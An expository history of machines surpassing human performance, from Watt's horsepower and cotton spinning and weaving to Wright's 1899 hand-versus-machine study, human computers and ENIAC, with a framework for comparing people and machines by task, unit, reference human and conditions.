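# How machines came to exceed human abilities, from steam power to AI, and how to compare people and AI on several dimensions

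## What it means for a machine to exceed people

Since the eighteenth century, people have built machines that outperform them at one kind of work after another. Steam engines exceeded the strength of people and animals. Factory machinery did repetitive work faster than people could by hand, and calculating machines and computers surpassed people at arithmetic and record-keeping. Artificial intelligence (AI), the branch of computing concerned with tasks that seem to require thought, has since extended the list to playing chess, recognizing images, writing programs and a growing share of other mental work. None of these machines exceeded people at everything.

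### The four parts of a comparison

A claim that a machine exceeds people needs four parts. The first is a task, such as adding a column of numbers. The second is a unit for scoring the task, such as seconds, errors or dollars. The third is a reference human, the person or group that the machine has to beat, which may be an average adult, a trained worker or the best expert alive. The fourth is the set of conditions, including what each side receives at the start, which tools it may use, and when the clock starts and stops. If any part is left unstated, two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the machine won.

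If typing time counts, a person can beat a pocket calculator at adding a long list of numbers. Aaryan Shukla, a 14-year-old from Maharashtra, India, added 100 four-digit numbers in his head in 30.9 seconds, according to Guinness World Records' *‘Human Calculator Kid’ shatters six world records with incredibly speedy mental maths* (2025). Doing the same sum on a calculator means keying in 400 digits and about 100 plus and equals signs, so matching his time would take about 16 keystrokes a second. ZME Science, a science news site, estimated that even a very fast typist would take at least a couple of minutes.

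If the clock starts only once the numbers are in the calculator's memory, the calculator wins easily, because an electronic circuit adds 100 numbers in far less than a second. The calculator also wins if the time includes typing but an ordinary adult takes Shukla's place, because most people need many minutes and a sheet of paper to add such a column.

Whether a machine beats a person also depends on the task. In *The Influence of verbalization on the pattern of cortical activation*, an experiment on mental arithmetic, participants answered multiplication problems in 0.77 seconds on average, about the time it takes to find and press a key or two. Ordinary people are therefore quicker than a calculator on such problems. On long multiplications, even the champion, Shukla, probably loses. Guinness World Records lists his record for multiplying ten pairs of eight-digit numbers as 2 minutes 35.41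 seconds, or about 15.5 seconds a pair. Keying in one such pair takes 18 keystrokes, which most people can manage in less time. However, the exact product has 15 or 16 digits, which a common eight-digit calculator can't display, so requiring the exact answer rules out the cheaper machines.

The size of the gap between people and machines also depends on the unit of measurement. Participants in the arithmetic experiment got 4.57% of the multiplications wrong, whereas a working calculator gives a wrong answer only when someone presses the wrong keys. Measured in money, the economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2007 that computation had become 73 trillion times cheaper than manual calculation. The labor economist David Autor reproduces this figure in lecture slides (Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*).

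Some writers consider contests between people and machines pointless, which is a reason not to rank the two in general, but not a reason to stop measuring what each can do. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Learning to Work with Our Increasingly Smart Machines* (2016) argues that it would have made no sense to treat the Industrial Revolution as a race between people and steam to see who was stronger, or between people and cars to see who was faster. People gained by using the machines. The calculator partly supports this argument, since it cannot add a column of numbers until somebody enters it, and the real contest is between a person with a calculator and a person without one. But a mine owner choosing between horses and an engine had to compare them somehow, and anyone who wants to know which work a machine can now do alone has to compare it with people.

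### Dimension, profile, human range and crossing date

A *dimension* is one respect in which people and machines can be compared, with its own unit. Seconds per sum, errors per hundred sums and cost per sum are different dimensions of the same task. A *profile* is the set of one person's or system's results across several dimensions. The calculator's profile combines near-perfect accuracy and a tiny cost per sum with slow entry of numbers. Shukla's combines extraordinary speed with two to three hours of practice a day, rising to four or five before a competition. The record tables omit this practice time.

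The *human range* is the span from beginner to best human performance on one measure, and even in arithmetic it is wide. *Oscillatory electroencephalographic patterns of arithmetic problem solving in fourth graders* reports that children took an average of 10.05 seconds to work out a multiplication step by step, and got 91.5% of such problems right. The slowest correct answer took 95 seconds. When they remembered the answer instead, they averaged 2.18 seconds. Shukla multiplied ten pairs of five-digit numbers in 51.69 seconds, or about 5.2 seconds per pair, which is about half the children's average for step-by-step work, on far harder problems. These figures give only a rough idea of the range, because a proper measurement would give the children and the champion the same problems.

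The best human performance can also improve. Shukla once took 25.19 seconds to add 50 five-digit numbers. About a year later he took 18.71 seconds, a quarter less, which is the record listed in Guinness World Records' *Fastest time to mentally add 50 five-digit numbers*. A machine that narrowly beat his first time might have been slower than his second.

A *crossing date* is the date when the best machine first passes a stated reference human on a stated measure. Because people's abilities vary widely, a single task has separate crossing dates for the beginner, the average adult, the trained worker and the champion, and these can be far apart. If the time spent typing counts, the pocket calculator passed the average adult at adding long columns of numbers as soon as it went on sale, but it has still not passed Shukla. A machine that has passed the best human is *superhuman* on that measure,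 and the word means little without a stated measure. Researchers who test AI systems have found that the choice of reference human is often the hardest part to settle.

### Wiener's two industrial revolutions

Histories of machines that exceed people usually divide them into an era of machines that replaced muscle and a later era of machines that replaced thought. The idea owes much to Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In his 1948 book *Cybernetics*, Wiener called the first industrial revolution "the devaluation of the human arm by the competition of machinery". He thought the next one would inevitably devalue the brain, starting with its "simpler and more routine decisions".

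Wiener's example of the first kind of devaluation contains all four parts of a comparison. The task is digging, the reference human is an American pick-and-shovel laborer competing with a steam shovel, the unit is cost, and the condition is that the laborer has to live on the wage. Wiener concluded that no wage the laborer could live on would be low enough to compete. This is a claim about price, and a machine can exceed every worker in strength yet still be too expensive to use.

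He thought skilled scientists and administrators might survive the second revolution, as skilled carpenters, mechanics and dressmakers had "in some degree" survived the first. But once the second revolution was complete, he wrote, a person of average ability or less would have nothing to sell that anyone would want to buy.

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950 and later revised, Wiener wrote that machines had so far displaced people and animals only as a source of power, apart from a fair number of isolated examples. He expected the new automatic machines to become established within ten to twenty years, barring a major war, and to be used for bookkeeping as readily as on the assembly line. He did not expect them to reach the corner grocery or the corner garage, which were too small to pay for the equipment or did work so varied that almost every job would require new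 instructions for the machine. He thought farm laborers had some protection too, because crops and weather varied and there was so much ground to cover.

The scheme spread quickly. In *Player Piano*, Vonnegut's (1952) novel about an automated America, a factory manager credits Wiener by name with the idea of two revolutions, and his secretary wonders about a further step: "First the muscle work, then the routine work, then, maybe, the real brainwork." Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the idea its best-known modern form in *The Second Machine Age* (2014). In an excerpt published in Policy Options, they wrote that steam power had allowed people to overcome the limits of muscle and that computers were now doing the same for mental power, which they defined as the ability to use our brains to understand and shape our surroundings.

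The two versions are more alike in outline than in content. Wiener was writing about what happens to the price of human work, while Brynjolfsson and McAfee were writing mainly about how much more humanity can get done. They were more guarded than Wiener about the price of work. They expected trouble for workers with only ordinary skills, but thought there had never been a better time to have special ones. Brynjolfsson told WBUR (2014), a Boston radio station, that earlier machines had tended to complement people by making human decisions more valuable, and that the new ones were in some cases substitutes. So the date when a machine exceeds people at one part of a job does not alone determine what happens to the workers, because the machine may raise the value of the parts that remain.

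### What the machines took over

Wiener divided the history of automation into two stages, while the business scholar Thomas Davenport and the editor Julia Kirby, in a 2016 book, divided it into three eras: the automation of exhausting work, then of work that follows rules, then of knowledge work. These eras roughly match the age of steam and the factory, the age of the computer and the age of AI. Over this history, machines came to supply four things in place of people: energy, fixed sequences of motion, the execution of stored instructions, and skills learned from data.

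Energy is the simplest dimension on which machines can exceed people. Steam engines first came into practical use pumping water out of mines, constant work that horses or, in the silver mines of New Spain, slaves had done before. The engine supplied the force, but a person still decided where to apply it. Wiener remembered crossing the ocean in 1915 on a ship where a steam engine normally turned the rudder and one quartermaster set the direction with a light wheel. In a storm, the ship's emergency steering wheels would have needed ten or more men.

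A machine that repeats a fixed sequence of motions also replaces some of the worker's guidance of the tool. A mechanic at an ordinary lathe has to watch the cutter and adjust it by hand, but by Wiener's time an automatic screw machine made screws in quantity with no serious human intervention. Reaching that point usually meant reorganizing the work first. Autor's *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* describes a blacksmith who made two muskets to the same design but filed each part to fit its own gun, so no part of one would fit the other. Mass production split such work into small, uniform steps that a machine or an untrained worker could repeat. The machine couldn't handle a part that came out differently, so the blacksmith's judgment either went into the design of the process or disappeared.

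A computer reads its sequence of instructions from memory instead of having it built into the hardware, so the same equipment can do a new task when given new instructions. Autor calls the computer a symbolic processor because it acts on abstract information, while earlier devices mostly acted on physical things. He points out that the human mind was previously the only general tool for such work. The computer's limit was that somebody had to write the instructions. Economists call tasks that follow explicit rules and procedures "routine". *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) gives the examples of accounting clerks, who recorded transactions and reconciled statements, and inventory clerks, who kept stock records and computed prices.

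People can ride bicycles, tell jokes and recognize an adult's face in a baby photograph without being able to explain how. The philosopher Michael Polanyi remarked in 1966 that we know more than we can tell. For decades this limited automation, because a programmer who wanted a robot to ride a bicycle had to specify every step and every exception. Modern AI systems learn from examples instead. Engineers supply data and a way of scoring the results, and the system adjusts itself until its results improve, so nobody has to write down the rules. This made it possible to automate much of the work that Wiener had thought might survive.

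### Where the eras overlap

The main weakness of the scheme is that its eras overlap. Some machines appeared long before the era it assigns them to. A hand-worked stocking frame, which knits by a mechanical sequence, existed in the reign of Elizabeth I, well before steam power. The Jacquard loom of 1801 wove patterns from instructions on punched cards, and Autor calls it the first commercial symbolic processor. Charles Babbage designed computing machines early in the nineteenth century. Wiener says they failed because a long train of gears loses so much power that too little remains to drive the last parts. Watt's steam engine had a governor, a pair of spinning balls that cut off steam when the engine ran too fast, so it regulated itself like the machines Wiener assigned to the second revolution.

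The idea that machines would take over mental work is nearly as old as the factory. *Fearsome Machines* (2017), MIT Technology Review's timeline of ideas about automation, includes Ada Lovelace's suggestion that a calculating machine might act on things other than numbers, such as by composing music. It also quotes the educator Mary Everest Boole, who classed calculation and reasoning with weaving and plowing as work for "clever combinations of iron and wood".

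Wiener conceded that it was too early to fix the boundary between his two revolutions. Davenport admitted in *Era 4.0* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2015) that the numbering of such eras, including his own, is "essentially arbitrary". Makrehchi divides the history differently in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), counting AI as the fourth revolution in about fifty years of computing, after the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone.

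The eras mark when a type of machine became good and cheap enough to displace people on a large scale, which may be a century or more after the first working example. Babbage had the idea of the computer, but his engines have no crossing date because they never beat the human calculators of his day at their job.

Skilled handwork and a good deal of unskilled handwork outlasted the arrival of the computer, which is stronger evidence against the idea that machines surpass people in muscle first and brain second. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, was advising people to get a job in plumbing. Cleaning, serving food and caring for people pay badly because most adults can learn them quickly, but Autor notes that computers could not do them, since they require dexterity, sight and common sense.

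## Power, spinning and weaving, 1760s to 1890s

### The power of a person and an engine

An adult doing steady physical work over an eight-hour day delivers about 75 watts of useful power. A fit person can produce many times that for a few seconds, so any comparison with an engine has to include how long the effort lasts.

James Watt, the Scottish engineer who improved the steam engine from the 1760s onward, wanted to tell customers how many horses an engine would replace. He estimated that a mill horse pulled with a force of 180 pounds as it walked around a circle with a 12-foot radius 144 times an hour. At that pace, the horse walks 2.4 × 2π × 12, or about 181 feet, each minute and does about 32,600 foot-pounds of work. Watt rounded this up to 33,000 foot-pounds a minute, which equals 746 watts. Few horses can work at that rate all day, so a mill owner who replaced ten horses with a ten-horsepower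 engine usually gained power.

One horsepower therefore equals the output of about ten laborers. Thomas Newcomen's mine pump of 1712 made twelve strokes a minute, each raising roughly ten gallons of water 51 yards. That is about 5.5 horsepower, or the output of 55 laborers. Because the engine could run day and night, matching it would have taken 165 laborers working in three shifts. The 50-horsepower engines that Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton supplied to the Albion Mills in London in the 1780s each equaled about 500 laborers. George Corliss's engine at the Philadelphia exhibition of 1876 produced 1,400 horsepower, equal to about 14,000 laborers.

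People stayed ahead of machines much longer in useful work per unit of energy consumed. Muscles turn roughly a fifth to a quarter of the energy they use into work. Newcomen's engine converted less than one percent of the heat from its coal into work, which was acceptable mainly because the engine stood at a coal mine.

Strength explains little of the advantage machines had over people in textiles. The engineer John Farey, writing in the 1820s, described a cotton mill whose 100-horsepower engine had, by his count, the strength of 880 men. It drove 50,000 spindles, and 750 people ran the whole mill. Farey reckoned that spinning as much by hand would take 200,000 people, which looks too high for ordinary yarn. Maw, Solar and colleagues estimate in *After the great inventions* (2022) that a full-time spinner at a wheel made about eight hanks of coarse yarn a day, each 840 yards long. At that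 rate, about 16,000 spinners could have matched the mill, still eighteen times the number of men whose strength the engine equaled. Each spindle took at most 1.5 watts, so one laborer was strong enough to turn fifty of them, and the hard part was guiding fifty threads at once.

### Spinning

*Edward Baines on the Mechanization of Spinning 1835*, an extract from a journalist's history of the British cotton trade, describes spinning by hand. The spinner turned a wheel with one hand to turn the spindle, and with the other drew short rolls of combed cotton into a thick, lightly twisted thread called a roving. She then drew and twisted the roving again into yarn, stopping after each length to wind it on to the spindle. Her fingers controlled the thickness of the thread and eased the pull before it broke.

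Preparing and spinning yarn was so slow that it delayed the whole cloth trade. William Radcliffe, a cloth manufacturer, recalled in a memoir excerpted in Modern History Sourcebook that one weaver used all the yarn that six to eight people could prepare and spin.

James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, from the mid-1760s, kept the spinning wheel's stop-and-start sequence but gripped a row of rovings in a sliding clamp, so that one movement of the spinner's arm drew out many threads. Richard Arkwright's water-frame, from later that decade, used pairs of rollers instead of fingers to draw out the cotton. Each pair turned faster than the one before it, which stretched the cotton as it passed through.

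Samuel Crompton combined the two methods around 1779 in the spinning mule. Rollers fed out a soft thread while a carriage holding the spindles moved away from them at a matching speed, so the thread bore almost no strain until it had enough twist to hold together. The rollers then stopped, the spindles finished the twist, and the carriage rolled back as the spindles wound the new length. On early mules the spinner moved the carriage with hand and knee and had to judge the winding speed. Richard Roberts's self-acting mule, which he patented in 1825, automated that judgment too.

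Each spindle on the first spinning machines produced yarn more slowly than a woman at a wheel. Maw and colleagues find that none of the machines produced more than two hanks per spindle per day, a quarter of the hand spinner's rate. They made finer yarn, which takes longer to spin, and they could not match the dexterity of human fingers, so threads broke and work stopped for repairs. A jenny with 16 spindles therefore multiplied a spinner's output by only about three. The first mules raised output per worker about fivefold, and the first water-frames a little more than sixfold. In 1772 Arkwright expected that each worker in his new factory would soon spin a thousand hanks a day, but no one reached that rate until well into the nineteenth century.

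Most of the gain came from later improvements to these machines. Output per mule worker rose almost sixfold between the 1790s and the early 1830s. The average mule had 76 percent more spindles, each worker handled 39 percent more mules, and each spindle produced 140 percent more yarn, mainly because it turned faster. A man minding two mules with 298 spindles each made three hanks per spindle, or 1,788 hanks a day, nearly as many as a hand spinner made in a 250-day year. But he had two full-time child assistants, so daily output per person was about 600 hanks.

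A fairer measure also counts the people who prepared the cotton. The pounds of yarn in the table are estimates by Maw and colleagues. The last column converts them into days, assuming 250 working days a year.

| Method or date | Pounds of yarn per worker per year | Working days per 100 pounds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spinning wheel | 94 | 266 |
| Early jenny | 187 | 134 |
| British industry, late 1780s | 223 | 112 |
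| British industry, 1817 | 894 | 28 |
| British industry, 1850 | 2,919 | 9 |

Histories of the period more often cite figures from *The Spinning Mule* (1970), by the textile engineer Harold Catling. Catling wrote that processing 100 pounds of cotton took 50,000 hours of work for Indian hand spinners, 2,000 with Crompton's mule, 1,000 with a 100-spindle mule of about 1790, 300 with the power-assisted mules of about 1795, and 135 with Roberts's self-acting mule.

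Catling's starting point is hard to reconcile with the table, where 266 days of ten to twelve hours come to about 3,000 hours. The fineness of the yarn probably explains most of the difference. Spinners number yarn by how many hanks of a fixed length weigh a pound, so a pound of fine number 80 yarn contains five times the length of thread in a pound of coarse number 16, and the best Indian yarn was very fine. Maw and colleagues warn that historians who concentrated on fine yarn have overstated the early gains. Crompton's mule may have cut the labor needed for fine yarn by a factor of 25, but the gains were smaller for the coarse yarn that English cottagers spun.

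Quality improved unevenly as well. According to *Spinning A Revolution*, an account by the Belper North Mill museum, the jenny could make good thread on one cycle and very poor thread on the next, while the water-frame's thread was consistent but well below the quality a hand spinner could achieve. In the middle of the nineteenth century, British writers conceded that their machines had only recently equaled the finest Indian yarn, which spinners made with a simple hand tool, moistening the thread between finger and thumb. Women with switches still beat the finest raw cotton clean before spinning, although a machine could do the job with a twentieth of the labor.

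People still mended broken threads throughout this period. Child workers called piecers walked beside the moving carriage and twisted the broken ends together. In the 1830s many spinners minded only one mule, with two or three helpers. Late in the century, the economist Schulze-Gaevernitz reported that a Lancashire spinner always minded a pair. By then a single mule could carry more than a thousand spindles, but the usual crew for a pair was still a minder and two boys.

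### Weaving

A hand weaver repeatedly presses pedals to lift some of the lengthwise threads, throws a shuttle carrying the crosswise thread through the gap, and swings a frame, called the lathe, to beat the new thread against the cloth. A power loom drives all these movements from one turning shaft and hits each thread with the same force. Even experienced hand weavers who stopped for a few hours found it hard to resume with the same force as before, so the cloth came out uneven.

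Early power looms saved little labor because each needed its own attendant, who had to stop it every so often to stiffen the lengthwise threads with paste. Without the paste, the threads would not survive the rubbing. Soon after 1800 Thomas Johnson, working for Radcliffe, developed a machine that pasted the threads before they reached the loom, and one person could then tend two looms.

A manufacturer gave Baines figures for one kind of plain shirting, woven in pieces 24 yards long, and Baines printed them in 1835.

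| Worker | Looms | Pieces per week | Yards per week |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Very good hand weaver, aged 25 or 30 | 1 | 2 | 48 |
| Steam-loom weaver, about 15, in 1823 | 2 | 7 | 168 |
| Steam-loom weaver, about 15, in 1826 | 2 | 12 | 288 |
| Steam-loom weaver, 15 to 20, with a girl of about 12, in 1833 | 4 | 18 | 432 |

The comparison is unusually good for its time because it holds the cloth constant, down to the number of threads per inch, and compares adolescents with a very good adult. But the last row gives the output of two workers, so the figures are weaker evidence of continuous advance than Baines thought. If the girl counts as half a worker, output per worker in 1833 was 12 pieces, the same as in 1826, and if she counts as a whole worker, it had fallen to nine.

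Hand weavers remained numerous at first, even though power looms outperformed them sixfold. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,000 in 1820 and perhaps 100,000 in 1833. Estimates for hand looms in cotton were about 240,000 in 1820, and Baines put them at no fewer than 250,000 in the early 1830s. Pay collapsed long before employment did. According to the local-history site Cottontown, a hand-loom weaver earned £2 a week in 1805, but by the 1820s few earned as much as seven shillings (35p). Factory owners who had power looms kept hand weavers as a reserve and laid them off first when trade was bad.

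Power looms were also slow to take over patterned cloth. In the 1830s manufacturers used them mainly for plain calicoes and fustians, although they could already weave moderately complicated patterns and several other fibers. Elaborate patterns were woven on a separate line of machines, descended from the French looms that the Jacquard loom perfected. Weber (2021) points out in *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs* that these machines replaced the intricate skill of master weavers much more than their strength.

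Machines also came to print patterns on cloth much faster than people could. A printer working by hand had to press a carved block on to a 28-yard piece of cloth 448 times for each color. A machine with engraved copper cylinders printed the piece in a minute or two, and a man and a boy running it did the work of a hundred block printers and their hundred boys. But the cylinders could not line up different colors as exactly as a person with a block, so printers finished the best goods by hand.

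### John Henry

The most famous contest of the period may never have taken place. In the ballad, John Henry, a Black railroad worker who hammers a steel drill into rock, races a steam drill, wins, and dies of the effort. In many versions, he drills fourteen or fifteen feet while the machine drills nine.

The evidence that John Henry raced a steam drill comes mostly from memory. In the 1920s the sociologist Guy Johnson and the folklorist Louis Chappell each collected statements from people connected with the Big Bend Tunnel in West Virginia, which crews dug in the early 1870s. Some said they had seen the contest or known people who had, but others who had been there denied that it happened, and nobody has found a report from the time. The historian Scott Reynolds Nelson argued in *Steel Drivin' Man* (2006) that the race took place at the Lewis Tunnel in Virginia. He found a prisoner named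 John William Henry whom the state had leased to the railroad, and records of steam drills working there alongside convicts. A third theory puts the race in Alabama in 1887. Weber calls the story apocryphal but gives no argument. Hand drillers did work near steam drills, and a man of that name was probably among them, but nobody has established that he raced one.

A tunnel contractor could have learned little from the race, even if every word of the story were true. If the drill bored nine feet in one shift, a second crew could have bored another nine with it by the next morning, while John Henry, had he survived, would have needed sleep. But the contractor also had to pay for a boiler, fuel, mechanics and the days lost to breakdowns, which were frequent with early drills, and leased convict labor was cheap. He needed to know the cost per foot over a year, which could be lower with a machine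 even if it lost the race.

### The Hand and Machine Labor study

In 1894 the US Congress asked the Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, to investigate the relative productive power of hand and machine labor. Congress was in a hurry because the men who knew the old methods were dying. An earlier report by Wright had given a few examples. In one, a man with hand tools made one musket stock in a ten-hour day, while three men with specialized machines made 125 to 150, so each worker produced 40 to 50 times as many. The new investigation took five years and filled two volumes, published in 1899 as *Hand and Machine Labor*.

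Wright's agents looked for pairs of workshops that made the same product, one by traditional methods and the other with the most modern machinery. They found 672 pairs, of which 626 were in manufacturing. They specified the products narrowly, for example 50 dozen triangular saw files four inches long. For each workshop they listed every operation in order, with the tools, the source of power, the workers and the time taken. They then marked which hand operations corresponded to which machine operations, and scaled the times to the same quantity of goods.

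*"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2019) compares how a shoemaker and a factory made 100 pairs of men's laced shoes. The shoemaker's work took 72 operations and the factory's took 173, of which 80 used steam power. The shoemaker carved a wooden form, or last, for each customer, which took 54 minutes and 24 seconds a pair, or about 91 hours for all 100. The factory bought standard lasts and used them for thousands of pairs. This saved most of the 91 hours, but customers who wanted shoes fitted to their own feet lost that option.

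Wright could not summarize the results, because nobody in 1899 had a practical way to process so many linked operations. Atack and colleagues digitized the tables and found that machine production took about one-seventh of the labor time of hand production on average. Their reanalysis, *Mechanization Takes Command?* (2022), focuses on 4,405 operations, or small groups of operations, that the agents had matched between the two methods. By machine, these took on average 17 percent of the time they took by hand, almost a sixfold gain.

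The reanalysis then asks how much of the gain came from machinery driven by steam or water. Because the gains multiply, the calculation uses logarithms. The average difference in the logarithm of time was −1.761. Within the same product, operations that used power had a difference larger by 1.037 than operations that did not, which corresponds to a 65 percent cut in time. But only 55.2 percent of the operations used power, so its share of the whole is

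(1.037 × 0.552) ÷ 1.761 = 0.325,

or about a third. Put another way, powered machinery multiplied output per hour by about 1.8 on average, and everything else about the factory multiplied it by about 3.3.

The estimate of a third may be too high. Owners would have put power first where they expected it to save the most time, which makes power look more effective than it was. To correct for this, Atack and colleagues gave an expert in the history of technology only a list of the words describing the operations, such as "sewing", "cutting" and "overseeing". The expert marked which operations machinery could feasibly have done by the end of the century, and the researchers then used only the differences in power use that these marks predicted. The estimated share fell to about a quarter, although the margin of error includes the original third.

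Part of the remainder came from organization. Finer division of labor accounted for about 16 percent of the gap, and production in large batches for a little over 2 percent. Factory workdays were also slightly shorter, which seems to have helped a little. Much of the gap has no measured explanation. Nearly half of the matched operations were still done by hand in factories, and these too had become much faster. Wright had believed they were mostly "simple and unimportant".

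The sample was not random, and it has biases in both directions. The agents sought out the most modern factories, while only a quarter of the hand workshops dated from the 1890s. On average, the hand records were almost three decades older than the machine records, and one went back to 1813. Atack and colleagues estimate that American manufacturing productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year over the century, or about 4.4-fold in total, compared with sixfold in the sample. The agents judged the machine-made product better in cases covering 63 percent of the matched operations and the handmade product better in cases covering under 6 percent, so poor quality does not explain the factories' speed.

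Very little of the old work disappeared outright. Across the products in the 2022 reanalysis, 329 hand operations had no counterpart in the factory, while 3,275 factory operations had no counterpart in the workshop. Many of the new operations were needed to run a factory, such as firing the boiler, supervising, and inspecting goods that many people had worked on. New operations took up 16 percent of factory labor time, five times the share that the vanished operations had taken in the workshop. Atack and colleagues read this as a net addition to the demand for labor. The new operations did take a larger share of labor time, but the factory's total labor time was only a seventh as large, so they may well have taken fewer hours per pair of shoes than the vanished operations had.

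Each person came to do a narrower range of work. The typical hand worker performed two operations on a product, and the typical factory worker performed one. Blacksmiths who had made rakes and plows turned to repairing them or closed their shops. *De-skilling* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2024), a working paper based on the same records, attributes only 7 to 15 percent of this loss of craft skill to powered machinery. Much of the loss came from owners splitting the work into small steps, with or without engines.

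### Weavers and horses

The economist James Bessen found that nineteenth-century machinery cut the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth in the United States by 98 percent. Yet the country had about four times as many factory weavers in 1900 as in 1830.

Employment equals the yards of cloth sold multiplied by the labor in each yard. When the labor per yard falls to a fiftieth, sales have to grow more than fifty times for employment to rise, and for most of the century they did. Many people in 1800 owned very little clothing, so they bought far more cloth when it became cheap. Bessen argues that lower prices stopped having this effect once people had most of the cloth they wanted. Further savings in labor then reduced the number of jobs, and textile employment fell through much of the twentieth century.

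British cotton followed a similar course. The industry had about 10 million spindles in the early 1830s and 50 million by the 1880s, and its factory workforce grew from 220,000 in 1835 to 504,000 in 1885. Hand-loom weavers gained little from this growth. Bessen's count covers factory weavers, many of them young women, and mills seldom hired middle-aged men who wove at home.

Horses kept working long after engines became stronger than they were. Newcomen's engine was stronger than any horse in 1712, but it was fixed in its building, and later locomotives could run only on rails. Railways created work for horses because goods still had to be moved between the station and the door. According to the economic historian Gregory Clark's figures, the number of working horses in Britain peaked in 1901, at about 3.25 million, almost two centuries after Newcomen's engine. Trucks and tractors then took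 over the remaining jobs, and by 1924 fewer than two million working horses were left. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about three million in 1960.

Growing demand for transport did not keep horses in work, because the new vehicles needed drivers and mechanics but not horses. Like Wiener's laborer with a shovel, a horse has a minimum cost, which is its feed and stabling. Once a horse's work was worth less than that, owners stopped breeding replacements.

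## Calculation by machine and the first lists of human and machine abilities, 1790s to 1960s

### Dividing arithmetic into steps

Factory owners sped up shoemaking and spinning by splitting the work into small steps, and the organizers of large calculations did the same with arithmetic. Navigators, surveyors and gunners looked up many of the numbers they needed in printed tables, which people calculated by hand. Until the middle of the twentieth century, "computer" usually meant a person who did such calculations.

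From 1767, human computers working for the British *Nautical Almanac*, a yearly book of tables for finding a ship's position, filled in the blanks on instruction sheets devised by Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal. *Any ciphers with your supper, sir?*, a Times Higher Education review of a history of human computers, likens the sheets to programs.

In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony set out to produce new logarithmic and trigonometric tables. (A table of logarithms lets people multiply two numbers by adding their logarithms.) He divided his staff into three levels. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, and a second group turned the formulas into instructions. According to History of Information's *de Prony Produces Mathematical Tables Calculated by Hairdressers*, about ninety people with no mathematical training carried out the instructions. Many were hairdressers who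 had lost their work in the Revolution.

The bottom group could do the calculations because de Prony used the method of differences, which replaces multiplication with addition. For example, the expression x² + x + 41 has the values 41, 43, 47, 53 and 61 when x is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The gaps between these values are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and each gap is 2 larger than the one before. To find the next value, a worker adds 2 to the last gap, which gives 10, and adds 10 to 61, which gives 71. A suitable expression of this kind approximates logarithms very closely over a short stretch of the table. The second group worked out the starting numbers for each stretch, and the bottom group added and subtracted until the stretch was full. An error in one addition carried into every later value in the stretch, so the work needed constant checking.

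Even with this division of labor, the tables took eight years and filled 19 manuscript volumes. The first book made from them, a shortened version, appeared in 1891, according to History of Information's *The Tables of de Prony Are Finally Published*.

Charles Babbage saw that if a person could do the lowest level of the work without understanding it, a machine might do it too. He wrote in 1832 that the calculations at this level "may almost be termed mechanical". The historian Lorraine Daston recounts that he proposed to replace the workers who did them with an engine and keep only enough people to copy down its results. His Difference Engine, which he began designing in 1822, stored each difference on a column of numbered wheels and added each column to the next as the operator turned a handle.

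Babbage never finished a full-sized engine. Wiener blamed the power lost in long trains of gears, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the Science Museum in London built Babbage's second difference engine in 1991 and it calculated correctly. The Difference Engine would have replaced only the workers at de Prony's bottom level, since people would still have had to choose the formulas and work out the starting numbers. Babbage also designed an Analytical Engine, which could have done any sequence of arithmetic by reading instructions from punched cards like those of the Jacquard loom.

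### The computing offices

Machines that could do a clerk's arithmetic were rare until the end of the nineteenth century. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimates that manufacturers had made only about 330 calculating machines by 1870 and 8,200 by 1900, but 910,000 by 1920. The early ones were also hard to use. Nordhaus tried a version of the arithmometer, a French calculator patented in 1820, and gave up after an hour without completing a single addition.

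In 1909, the Burroughs Adding Machine Company published an early comparison with a human baseline. A clerk paid eight dollars a week took nine minutes to list and add a long column of figures by hand, and a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine. The company was advertising its own product, but it used the same clerk for both. Herman Hollerith's tabulator, a more specialized machine, processed 10,491 punched cards in five and a half hours in an 1889 government test, or about one card every two seconds. It could do little besides count how many people fell into each category of a census.

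For decades such machines made human computers faster without replacing them. David Alan Grier's history *When Computers Were Human* (2005) describes their offices, where planners with some mathematical background split each calculation into steps. According to the Mathematical Association of America's review of the book, the computers were mostly high school graduates who needed a job and knew little about the project they were calculating for. Another computer, called the comparator, checked the finished work for discrepancies.

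One of the largest offices, the Mathematical Tables Project, still employed more than 300 human computers in 1940, and half of them used pencil and paper, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The Works Progress Administration, an American agency that created jobs during the Depression, funded the project, so it had a reason to prefer people to machines. IBM began selling its 701 electronic computer in 1952, and by the 1960s machines did nearly all such work.

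### One trajectory, calculated three ways

During the Second World War the US Army needed firing tables, which told gunners how high to aim for a given distance. Each combination of gun and ammunition needed its own table, and each table required calculating many trajectories. No simple formula gives a shell's path, because air resistance changes with the shell's speed and height. A computer therefore divided the flight into short steps and, for each one, worked out the drag, then the new speed and then the new position.

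*The ENIAC Story* (Weik, 1961) compares three ways of calculating a shell's 60-second flight. A skilled person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours. The differential analyzer took 15 minutes, so it was 80 times as fast. It represented quantities by turning shafts and wheels, and added up changes continuously instead of in steps. ENIAC, the electronic computer that the Army commissioned from the University of Pennsylvania in 1943, took 30 seconds, half the shell's flight time. This made it 2,400 times as fast as the person. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* puts the desk calculation at 12 hours, which would make ENIAC 1,440 times as fast as the person.

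These times leave out the preparation. ENIAC's operators set up each new problem by setting switches and plugging in cables, which took weeks, including the checks. If the preparation took two 40-hour weeks, a person who started at the same time would have finished four trajectories before ENIAC began its first. ENIAC's advantage came when it repeated the same calculation many times. Three thousand trajectories, roughly what a firing table might need, would have taken one person 60,000 hours, or about 30 working years, and ENIAC 25 hours of running time.

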